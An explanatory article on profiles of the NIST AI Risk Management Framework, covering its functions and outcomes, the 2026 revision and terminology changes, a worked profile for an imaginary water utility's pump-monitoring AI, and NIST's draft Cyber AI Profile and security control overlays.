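# Profiles of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for sectors, use cases and general-purpose AI

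## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its current status

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 for any organisation that designs, builds, buys or uses AI systems. NIST wrote it for every sector, so a bank and a hospital can use the same text. A profile adapts the framework to one sector, use or kind of technology by identifying the most relevant parts and explaining what they involve in that context.

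NIST is a standards and measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce. It does not regulate AI. It publishes standards, guidelines and test methods, and one of its units, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests the most advanced models, but NIST cannot fine a developer or take a product off the market. The framework goes back to Congress, which gave NIST the task of writing it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The House Science Committee (2026), in a paper for a January hearing, describes the result as a voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI risks. An organisation that ignores it breaks no law by doing so. (A contract or a statute can oblige somebody to follow the framework, but then the force comes from the contract or the statute.)

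NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains in an appendix why AI needed a new framework when companies already had plenty of guidance on software, security and privacy. The data behind an AI system can go stale, or may never have represented the setting where people use the system. Large pre-trained models fail in ways that are hard to predict, and testers often struggle to decide what to test. NIST thought the older frameworks could not adequately deal with harmful bias, generative AI, or attacks specific to machine learning, such as extracting a model by querying it.

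NIST drafted the framework publicly, through a request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts for comment. It wanted the framework to apply to any AI technology and to be usable under whatever laws an organisation is subject to. Where a sector already has rules on acceptable risk, NIST advises organisations to follow them.

### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST calls the working part of the framework the Core. It has four functions:

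- **Govern** covers the policies, responsibilities and culture through which an organisation handles AI risk, and it runs through the other three functions.
- **Map** establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users and the people it could harm, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking the risks that the mapping turned up, with numbers where possible and qualitative methods where not.
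- **Manage** covers deciding what to do about those risks, putting resources behind the decision, and responding when something goes wrong.

The functions divide into 19 categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory states one outcome the organisation should achieve.

Manage 2.4, for example, is an outcome in the Manage function, under the category Manage 2, which covers strategies for getting the most benefit from AI while limiting its negative impacts. The outcome is that an organisation has working mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, for replacing, disconnecting or switching off any AI system that shows "performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use". It does not specify who those people are, how fast they must act, or how far a system must depart from its intended use before they do.

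NIST suggests that most users put the Govern outcomes in place first, then start on Map. Beyond that, they can work in any order. An organisation may apply all 72 subcategories or choose among them, and NIST states that the actions in the Core are not a checklist.

### What counts as trustworthy

The framework's other main component is a list of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Each has a matching subcategory under Measure 2, the category for evaluating systems.

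| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it | Measure 2.5 |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Measure 2.6 |
| Secure and resilient | The system resists attack, and copes with or recovers from unexpected events | Measure 2.7 |
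| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results | Measure 2.8 |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context | Measure 2.9 |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about them | Measure 2.10 |
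| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination, whether or not anybody intended them | Measure 2.11 |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics, because outsiders can hardly judge whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

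The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST says that analysis can show whether a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake in the setting, and NIST asks only that organisations resolve the tradeoff transparently and be able to justify their decision.

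### Outcomes instead of methods

From the start, NIST wanted the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". This follows fairly directly from the decision to cover everything. A test that makes sense for a credit-scoring model may be useless for a chatbot, and requiring a particular method would tie the framework to the technology of the time. NIST also had no settled method to prescribe, because in 2023 experts did not agree on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk or trustworthiness. NIST keeps an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, with more concrete suggested actions, which are also voluntary.

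The drawback is that users have to make most of the hard decisions. They choose the metrics, the values a system must reach on them, and which tradeoffs to accept. Above all, they set their own risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims, which NIST declined to prescribe. The relevant outcome, Map 1.5, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

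Suppose two hospitals test the same triage software and both find that it misses one urgent case in 500. The first hospital had documented a tolerance of one in 1,000, and the second a tolerance of one in 100, so both have achieved Map 1.5. Measure 2.6 requires that a system's remaining risk not exceed the organisation's tolerance. The first hospital should therefore hold the software back, while the second passes on this point. Both have followed the framework correctly, although the danger to a patient is the same in each, and the framework does not determine which tolerance is better.

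(Real hospitals are not quite so free. Law, regulation and professional standards limit what they may tolerate, and NIST expects them to respect those limits. But for many uses of AI no such limits exist yet, and there NIST advises only that organisations define a "reasonable" tolerance. It also concedes that where nobody has worked out how to specify tolerances, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.)

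NIST did go further on unacceptable risk, saying that development and deployment of a system that presents it should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risks. NIST did not say how an organisation would recognise a catastrophic risk before the catastrophe occurred.

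Profiles exist to fill this gap. A group of hospitals, a regulator or a team of researchers can agree on what Measure 2.6 should involve for triage software, so each hospital no longer has to decide for itself. Each profile is worth checking, because it may only restate the general outcome without saying what it involves for hospitals.

### Politics and the revision

The framework has outlasted a change of president, partly because it rests on a statute. Much other federal AI guidance of the period came out of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and described the revoked policy in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". An order of 23 January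 2025, reprinted by CustomsMobile, instructed the President's advisers to review all policies, directives, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110. NIST had published the AI RMF nine months before Order 14110, under the 2020 Act, so it was not one of these actions and the revocation left it in place.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House called on NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, ETO AGORA copy). The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values.

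Taken literally, this edit is smaller than it sounds. The text of version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change", but it does mention diversity, equity and inclusion. A whole category, Govern 3, is about giving priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. Map 1.2 also includes demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. The closest topic to climate change is in Measure 2.12, which covers assessing the environmental impact of training and managing AI models and matches none of the seven characteristics.

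Under a broader reading of the instruction, NIST might also remove Measure 2.12 and the general references to the planet, or rework the passages on fairness, where it mentions "equity" alongside equality. The instruction does not obviously cover Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, but it comes close enough that people who rely on the measure have reason to watch for changes.

Changing the framework's numbering would also cause problems, because profiles cite subcategories by number. If NIST removed Govern 3 entirely, that would remove Govern 3.2 too, which covers defining who does what when people work with and oversee AI systems. Govern 3.2 is unrelated to the make-up of the workforce, and it is important to any profile concerned with human oversight. NIST could easily move it elsewhere, but every profile that cites it would then need correcting.

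The law firm Arnold & Porter concluded in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that companies that have built their AI governance on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to protect against the risks that NIST removes from it. The framework is voluntary, so companies are free to add to it or to keep using version 1.0 for as long as they like.

The Action Plan called for cuts to the general framework, but it also called for more of the sector-specific work that profiles do. In *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), ANSI, the body that coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, highlights a recommendation that NIST lead efforts in particular domains, such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The reason given is that many sectors have been slow to adopt AI because they lack clear standards on governance and risk.

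NIST says on its AI resource site that a revised version of the framework is in progress, quoting the Action Plan's instruction as background, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page has a similar statement. No revised draft had surfaced by 6 December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction. In the autumn, NIST invited comments on other AI documents that are easy to confuse with the revision. These included a framework for evaluating AI systems, with comments due by 6 October, and a draft on attacks against machine learning, open for comment until 18 December.

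Under NIST's numbering scheme, the coming revision will be version 1.1 if it is minor, and the first digit will change only if it is major. NIST had already planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028 at the latest. Until a new version appears, version 1.0 of the voluntary framework remains current, and existing profiles refer to it.

### From "AI" to "SI"

Much of the framework material on NIST's website is now filed under "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material.

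The order changes terminology. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it applies to new documents, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier publications stay as they are unless separately amended. The order defines SI using the statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters. In the AI industry, however, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A federal document on "SI risk" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence in that sense.

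The definition could still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. That period ended in late November. Congress would have to pass any new statutory definition, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley thinks the change could be a nuisance for companies, whose compliance programmes use the older term, as do state laws and international standards.

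Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. NIST announced that it was updating its communications and renamed the AI programme of its Information Technology Laboratory the "SI Program", though the programme's page still has a heading about "Using AI to Enhance Productivity". The draft on machine-learning attacks, announced on 9 November (NIST, 2026), is an "SI Report" and deals with "Agentic SI Systems", usually called AI agents. The framework has kept its name, and the link to it still reads "AI Risk Management Framework" on the topic page that NIST retitled *Super intelligence* the day after the order.

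## What a profile is and how one is made

A profile is a ranked selection of the AI RMF outcomes that matter for one sector, use or technology, with an explanation of what achieving each would involve there. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a short section of the framework, defines a use-case profile as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories "for a specific setting or application", based on the framework user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST's examples are profiles for hiring and fair housing.

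### The kinds of profile

Besides use-case profiles, NIST describes cross-sectoral profiles, which cover a technology or activity common to many sectors, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement. NIST also distinguishes a current profile, which records how an organisation or sector manages AI risk now, from a target profile, which records the outcomes it needs in order to reach its goals. Comparing the two shows which of those outcomes it has yet to achieve.

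These labels overlap. A hiring profile that a trade body publishes for its members is both a use-case profile and a target profile, because it describes the outcomes the members should aim for. Each employer then has to write its own current profile, because the trade body does not know what the employer's recruiters do. In slides for one workshop, NIST staff used "profile" more narrowly, for whole sectors or technologies, and called a single bank's handling of its facial recognition a "use case". The framework's own definition of a profile covers both.

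The framework does not prescribe a template, so one profile may be a set of tables and another a long guidebook. This makes profiles awkward to compare, and it can be hard to tell whether the writers omitted an outcome on purpose. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, provides an optional outline.

NIST's own finished profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024), is cross-sectoral and covers AI that produces text, images and other content. It begins with 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (false content stated confidently) and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then suggests actions, grouped by subcategory. Each action is tagged with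 the risks it addresses and numbered, so MG-2.4-002 is the second action under Manage 2.4. Some subcategories have no actions because NIST drew on a working group that had concentrated on governance, the origins of content, testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The profile therefore reflects the evidence of mid-2024, when studies had found that language models gave someone planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. President Biden's Order 14110, which called for the profile, has since been revoked, but NIST still lists the profile among the framework's companions.

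### Origins in cybersecurity

NIST took the idea of profiles from its own work on computer security. In February 2013 President Obama ordered a voluntary framework to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and a year later NIST published the *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), usually known as the Cybersecurity Framework. It already had functions, categories and subcategories, as well as current and target profiles. The sentence in which NIST declines to prescribe a profile template is nearly identical in the two frameworks.

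NIST openly borrowed the idea of profiles from its Cybersecurity Framework. In October 2022, while the AI RMF was still a draft, the leader of the Cybersecurity Framework programme gave a workshop talk called *Exactly What Is An AI RMF Profile?* (Pascoe, 2022). It used cybersecurity profiles for satellite positioning and timing, the electricity grid and the financial sector as models. At that point NIST had only use-case, current and target profiles in mind. Cross-sectoral profiles appeared in the final text three months later.

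The older Cybersecurity Framework has tiers that grade the rigour of an organisation's risk management from "Partial" to "Adaptive". NIST planned tiers for the AI RMF too in an early concept paper, but version 1.0 has none. An organisation that wants to record how thorough it intends its AI risk management to be has to write that into its target profile.

### Making a profile, step by step

The AI RMF has no procedure for writing a profile, but the one for cybersecurity profiles can be used with little change. NIST (2024), a quick-start guide to Cybersecurity Framework profiles, divides the work into five steps, and CSET's template adds details that matter for AI.

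An imaginary water utility with 40 pumping stations has bought an AI system that reads vibration, temperature and electrical current from each pump and warns the maintenance team when a pump looks likely to fail. The supplier runs the model on its own servers. The system only gives warnings and cannot start or stop a pump.

The writers first set the scope by deciding which system the profile covers, under what conditions, and what to leave out. CSET also advises them to establish who can sign off work and who can accept a risk. In this example, the profile covers the warning system at all 40 stations. If the utility also has a chatbot for billing questions, that can have a separate profile, since an organisation may have any number of profiles. Setting the scope already rules out some outcomes. For example, Measure 2.2 doesn't apply because it concerns evaluations that involve human subjects,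 and testing a model on pump records involves none.

Next they gather the information they need, such as policies, legal requirements and maintenance records. If water utilities already had a shared profile (called a community profile in cybersecurity), this utility could start from it and adjust the priorities.

Then comes choosing and ranking the subcategories. NIST describes prioritisation as "the defining feature of a profile", and it is easy to see why, because few organisations have the staff to pursue 72 outcomes equally hard. The ranking can be a simple yes or no on whether an outcome is relevant, or it can have grades. In a sample that CSET made up for somebody operating an AI system, Measure 2.2 gets a low priority. Measure 2.3, on showing that the system performs well in conditions like those of real use, gets a medium one, and Measure 2.4, on monitoring the system in operation,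 a high one. A developer might well reverse the last two. (The Generative AI Profile selects subcategories but does not rank its actions, which leaves a small company with a long list and no obvious place to start.)

The utility should rank safety outcomes high for its pump monitor, even though no customer ever sees the system. NIST suggests that systems may need less attention at first if they interact only with other machines and learn from non-sensitive data, such as readings from the physical environment, and the pump monitor nearly fits that description. But NIST also warns that such systems can have downstream effects on safety. If a pump fails without warning at a station that has no spare, the pressure drops, hydrants and hospitals run short of water, and contaminated groundwater can get into the pipes.

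Interpreting the outcomes is the hardest step. Map 1.5 calls for a documented risk tolerance, and the utility might propose to tolerate missing 5% of faults. Suppose eight of its stations have no standby pump and together have about 12 faults a year. Missing one of those 12 would be a miss rate of about 8%, so in a typical year the utility could meet the 5% limit only by missing none. Over five years the same limit would allow three misses in 60 faults, which is more sensible but very slow to check. The utility would do better to set the limit as a number of faults, such as no more than one missed at these stations in any 12 months. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a system could avoid missing any faults by flagging every pump every day, which would make it useless.

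Some outcomes apply in ways that their wording does not suggest. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, can apply even to a system that monitors pumps. If the utility's oldest sensors are in its poorest districts, the system may miss more faults there, and people in those districts will lose water more often.

The writers then add actions and references under each outcome. NIST's guide has a sample row about controlling changes to computer settings. The goals in that row cite numbered safeguards from NIST's catalogue of security controls, so an engineer can look up what to do. The utility might cite the pump manufacturer's vibration limits. If the framework has no suitable outcome, the writers can add their own, as the Cybersecurity Framework has allowed since 2014.

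The utility then compares its current state with its target. The current profile has to record what people actually do. In the same sample row, the organisation has a written policy with a version number and a date, but staff do not follow it consistently, so the organisation rates itself 3 out of 5. It would probably have scored itself higher if it had looked only at the policy.

A newer way of writing profiles is to have an AI model draft them. NIST's *CSF 2.0*, a draft guide open for comment until 15 October 2026, includes prompts for drafting current and target cybersecurity profiles from an organisation's records. TechInformed reports that NIST expects this to cut the time for a first draft "from weeks to hours", with people reviewing the result. The difficulty is that a model that reads only policies will describe the organisation as if it followed all of them, so the notes from staff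 interviews used for a current profile are probably the most valuable input.

For the utility, part of the finished comparison could look like this:

| Outcome | Priority | Current state | Target state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: risk tolerance | High | The utility has no limit on missed faults | At most one missed fault in 12 months at the eight stations without a standby pump, and at most 20 false alarms a month overall | The operations director has to approve the limits |
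| Measure 2.3: performance in realistic conditions | Medium | The supplier tested the model on newer pumps elsewhere | A test on three years of the utility's own repair records, with separate results for its oldest pumps | The utility has the records but has not run the test |
| Measure 2.4: monitoring in operation | High | Staff log the warnings, but not the faults that came without one | A monthly check of warnings against repairs | Nobody has the job of recording missed faults |
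| Govern 6.2: plans for failures in a supplier's system | Medium | If the supplier's servers go down, the warnings stop and nobody notices | An alert within 15 minutes, with simple alarms on site that sound at fixed limits | Two of the eight stations have no such alarms |
| Manage 2.4: means to disengage or deactivate the system | High | Staff can ignore the warnings, but nobody has the authority to switch the system off | After a second missed fault in 12 months, the duty supervisor moves the eight stations to fixed alarms and daily inspections | There is no written rule, staff have never practised the change, and two stations have no alarms to fall back on |

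The last step is to plan the work by writing down an action, a priority, an owner, a deadline and the resources required for each gap. The two stations without fixed alarms appear twice in the utility's table, so fitting alarms there is a good place to start. The log of missed faults is nearly as urgent, because without it nobody can tell whether the utility is within its tolerance or when the supervisor should step in. If a gap is too expensive to close, the person with authority to accept the risk can do so, and the profile should record that decision. CSET recommends testing the profile with its users and setting a schedule for updates.

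### Manage 2.4 in three settings

What it takes to achieve Manage 2.4, the outcome on switching off a system, depends heavily on who is running the system and where.

The utility can easily switch its system off, but leaving the pumps unmonitored is dangerous, so most of the work goes into arranging a replacement. NIST's *Manage*, the AI RMF Playbook page for this function, recommends backup systems, thresholds for switching off, a review of what went wrong, and criteria for bringing a system back. The threshold needs special care here because when the system misses a fault, the pump looks healthy on the screen until it breaks. The utility therefore has to use repair records to decide when to switch the system off.

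A company that hosts a chatbot on its own servers can also cut off every user within minutes, but deciding when to do so is difficult because the intended use of a general chatbot is so broad that very little is clearly inconsistent with it. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests setting specific criteria for deactivation that fit the company's risk tolerance, but the company still has to write them. Unlike the utility, the company can also go back to an earlier version of the model, block one feature, or suspend one group of users. Shutting down the chatbot may also cut off service to businesses that have built products on it, so NIST suggests a communication plan with reasons, workarounds and contact details. NIST also lists users' emotional entanglement with the AI as something to consider under Govern 1.7, a related outcome on retiring systems.

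A developer that lets anybody download its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no way to switch the model off. It can take down the files, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but existing copies keep running on computers it does not control. NIST's suggestion of a communication plan explicitly covers open-source models, but telling people about a problem does not deactivate the model, and somebody misusing it will ignore the message. This developer therefore has to do most of the work for Manage 2.4 before release, while it can still decide not to publish. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a profile from the University of California, Berkeley, includes staged release among its safeguards for this outcome.

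The content of a profile also depends on who will use it. A hospital that downloads the same model can switch off its own copy at any time, so it can treat Manage 2.4 much as the utility does. The developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, so a developer's profile that only repeated the framework's wording would call for something the developer cannot do.

### How profiles differ from similar documents

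A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one framework with items in another. It might pair Manage 2.4 with a clause about shutdown in another standard, which saves a company from doing the same paperwork twice. It would not help the utility decide when to switch off its system. Barrett and colleagues put their profile in one document and the crosswalk from its guidance to standards and regulations in another.

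The AI RMF Playbook has suggestions for every subcategory, but it is not tailored to a particular setting and does not rank them. NIST tells organisations to borrow as many or as few as suit them. People writing a profile can adapt these suggestions to their setting, for example by turning a general suggestion about backup systems into a specific one about alarms at particular pumping stations.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. NIST offers no such certificate for following the AI RMF or a profile of it. The ISO certificate covers the organisation's management system, so it does not show that a particular model catches enough failing pumps.

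A profile is voluntary, though it may help a company comply with a binding regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. A company covered by the Act must comply or risk a fine.

### When a document is only "aligned" with NIST

Anyone can call a document "aligned" with the AI RMF, and many do, but the phrase may mean only that the writers borrowed the names of the four functions. NIST's definition of a profile is also loose, but it gives a workable test. The document should cover an identifiable setting or technology, choose among the framework's own outcomes, and explain what they involve there. A reader should be able to look up Manage 2.4 and find out what to do about it in that setting, or at least see that the writers left it out.

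Guides for companies in general fail this test. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has condensed the Manage function into more practical instructions, which may well be helpful, but they are for any company and so amount to a summary of the framework. A law-firm article published by JD Supra covers the 13 Manage subcategories in a similar way and calls them "controls". That word is misleading, because a control is a specific safeguard that an assessor can check, such as a written rule that tells the utility's supervisor when to switch off the system. Manage 2.4 by itself gives the assessor very little to check.

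A profile about AI may belong to a framework other than the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, for example, adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to cover securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A company that followed it would still need to deal with other risks, such as unfairness, separately.

The Berkeley profile counts as an AI RMF profile, although Barrett and colleagues define a profile more loosely, as a "targeted set of risk-management practices or controls". They intend theirs to work with other risk standards too. They write mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models, organise the guidance by AI RMF subcategory, and mark certain steps as the minimum.

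NIST's Generative AI Profile also adds to the framework, but some of its entries add very little. Govern 1.7 of the framework already covers processes for phasing out AI systems safely. The first action the profile suggests under it is to have protocols ensuring that generative AI systems can be deactivated when necessary, which hardly goes beyond the framework. The entries under Manage 2.4 are better because they at least call for specific criteria for deactivation and a process for escalating incidents.

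Failing the test does not make a document worse. A checklist written by experienced pump engineers who did not know the NIST framework might protect the water supply better than a vague profile would. But if the utility later had several AI systems, each with its own checklist, it would have no common set of outcomes for comparing them.

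## Cybersecurity profiles and security control overlays for AI

NIST has two main ways of adapting its security guidance to AI, and people often confuse them. A community profile ranks and interprets outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for organisations with shared interests, while an overlay adjusts individual safeguards from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST is developing a profile and a series of overlays for AI at the same time and presents them at the same workshops, which probably adds to the confusion.

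If the water utility from the previous section wants to control access to its pump-monitoring system, the relevant Cybersecurity Framework outcome is PR.AA-01, under which the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. A community profile can rate that outcome as urgent for AI and suggest giving each AI system its own account, but the utility still decides how to achieve it. Control AC-06 in SP 800-53 requires that each user or program get only the access its tasks need. An assessor can check the list of accounts to see whether the pump model can read payroll data.

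Overlays usually start from a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. NIST staff explained in *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the slides for a meeting on 14 January, that an overlay's writers can add, change or remove controls. They can also fill in the blanks that NIST leaves in many controls, such as how often to perform a task. Anybody can write an overlay. NIST has written them for industrial equipment and high-performance computing, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has one for high-value assets.

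Federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, so an overlay is likely to influence them more than a profile. Both are voluntary for most private companies.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025, after a year's work. More than 6,500 people had joined the group NIST set up to contribute to it. NIST developed the profile partly because security chiefs had said they were already busy with daily operations and needed help deciding what to do first about AI.

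In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the outcomes of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and comment on what AI changes. They work at NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The draft is for any organisation that develops AI, uses it or might face attackers who use it. They deliberately did not define AI, so the draft covers search engines and rule-based expert systems as well as language models. They also assume that the reader already has a cybersecurity programme, so a small company without one would have to start elsewhere.

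"Secure," one of the draft's three focus areas, covers protecting AI systems and whatever they depend on, including suppliers, training data and training infrastructure. Megas and colleagues think this is harder than protecting ordinary software because AI behaves less predictably and its weaknesses are more difficult to find and diagnose. Some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be no patch to install.

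"Defend" covers using AI for security work. An AI tool might sort through thousands of alerts, pick out the serious ones and suggest a response. Some security teams are trying out groups of AI agents that look for attacks, respond to them and check one another's work. One risk is that a tool confidently reports an attack that never happened.

"Thwart" is about attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing emails, imitate a manager's voice or find flaws in software. According to the draft, these attacks differ from older ones mainly in their speed, their scale and how little skill they require. This area applies even to organisations that use no AI.

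Most of the draft is tables, which take up about 70 pages. Each row covers one subcategory of the Cybersecurity Framework and begins with general considerations, followed by a column for each focus area. Each of these columns gives a proposed priority from 1 (highest) to 3, sample considerations and references to other guidance. The Defend column also lists opportunities for using AI.

### One outcome in three focus areas

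PR.AA-01, the outcome on identities and credentials, is a good example because AI affects it differently in each area. NIST used the row in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for an online meeting on 28 April. In paraphrase, it reads:

| Part of the row | Proposed priority | Considerations |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Give each AI system a unique, traceable identity and credentials, so that people can follow what it does |
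| Secure | 1 | An AI system may need its own account to work with other systems, and the organisation needs to be able to trace actions to the system that took them |
| Defend | 2 | AI can spot unusual logins that older rules might miss. AI agents used for defence also need traceable identities |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard cybersecurity practices apply, and they matter because AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of identities and credentials |

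For the utility, the entry under Secure would rule out the common shortcut of letting the AI system create work orders through a technician's account. With a shared account, nobody can tell afterwards whether the technician or the system made a particular change, and a separate account solves that problem. The entry adds little to the framework, since the original outcome already covers services as well as people, but somebody setting up an AI tool in a hurry could easily overlook the need for a separate account.

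The entry under Thwart has the highest priority even though it adds no new work, because priority reflects urgency. If attackers can steal passwords more easily, ordinary care with passwords becomes more urgent.

The row also cites 14 controls from SP 800-53, all on access or identification. A security team can use the profile to decide that identities need attention, then look up those controls to see what to put in place.

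### What reviewers asked NIST to change

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, including those made at the January workshop. Reviewers generally liked the idea of the profile. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, two initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, supported it.

According to NIST, workshop participants asked for worked examples for settings such as industrial equipment and more material on AI agents. They also wanted a filterable workbook and a machine-readable version of the document, which has 70 pages of tables. Some comments were about particular threats. For example, reviewers of the Thwart material wanted NIST to mention deepfakes directly in the relevant subcategories.

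Participants also asked NIST not to make the guidance too specific, because the technology changes so quickly that detailed advice would soon be out of date. This is hard to reconcile with the requests for worked examples and more practical help. One solution is to keep the profile general and put the details in the overlays, which NIST can revise separately. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, August 2026) lists both the profile's stability over time and specific, risk-based guidance among the workshop's themes.

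NIST held three online working sessions in the spring to settle the details. The April session dealt mainly with the priority ratings. Reviewers had asked how NIST arrived at them, what the levels meant, and why one subcategory could have different ratings in different focus areas. NIST offered four options:

1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for work that an organisation should do first.
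3. Replace the priorities with a rating of how far AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones.
4. Drop the ratings and keep only the considerations and references.

Option 3 would rate how much AI changes each outcome. Security chiefs could use the ratings to see where they have something to learn, but not to decide what to do first, which is what they had asked. In NIST's mock-up of this option, two ratings also seem to be the wrong way round by the option's own definition. The mock-up rates PR.AA-01 "Substantial" under Thwart, where standard practices apply, and "Minimal" under Secure, where AI systems may need new accounts. These ratings may have been placeholders.

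Dropping the ratings altogether would remove the ranking that makes the draft a profile, leaving something closer to a commentary on the Cybersecurity Framework.

The 5 May session covered AI agents and "zero trust", the principle that a system should not trust any user or device by default, even inside its own network. In the slides, also titled *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST proposed handling both topics by adding considerations to the subcategories where they matter most. Some reviewers had wanted a separate section on agents, and others had wanted agents to appear in every subcategory.

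In NIST's sample text in the revised Defend entry for PR.AA-01, agents can respond to suspicious logins automatically, for example by locking accounts. But workshop participants had told NIST in January that human involvement was still critical when AI does security work. If an agent mistakenly locked out the utility's duty supervisor during a pump failure, the lockout could do more harm than an attack. A later draft could avoid this by specifying which accounts an agent may lock without human approval.

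The last session, on 12 May, covered roles and the format of the finished profile.

### The control overlays

NIST's overlay project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the executive order on terminology. The content did not change. NIST starts from the premise that the controls for an AI system will be largely the same as those for any other software, so most organisations can build on their existing controls.

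There are five proposed use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes briefly:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, as in credit decisions or the screening of job applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- developing AI systems, where the overlay would connect SP 800-53 to NIST's existing guidance on secure development and on preventing misuse

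The planned publications are grouped differently from this list. NIST IR 8605 will explain the method, and four further volumes will contain the overlays. Volume A is for predictive AI, B for generative AI, and C for developers. Volume D, one of several federal efforts on agents, covers both single and multiple agents. An organisation that uses more than one kind of AI can combine the overlays.

Volume A is the furthest along. Before the January workshop, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of it, with 11 worked controls and 48 more under consideration.

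The method has four steps. NIST first chooses a use case, which for predictive AI covers two business processes. In one, an organisation uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and create work orders automatically, then updates the model according to the maintenance the equipment actually needed. (The water utility does something similar, but its system only gives warnings.) In the other, an employer uses AI to read CVs and predict which candidates will succeed, then updates the model after interviews and hires. Both processes can run on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's.

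NIST then assesses the risks by considering how known attacks and mitigations from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning would apply to the use case. The assessment is "notional" because NIST imagines a typical organisation and cannot know the weak points of a real one.

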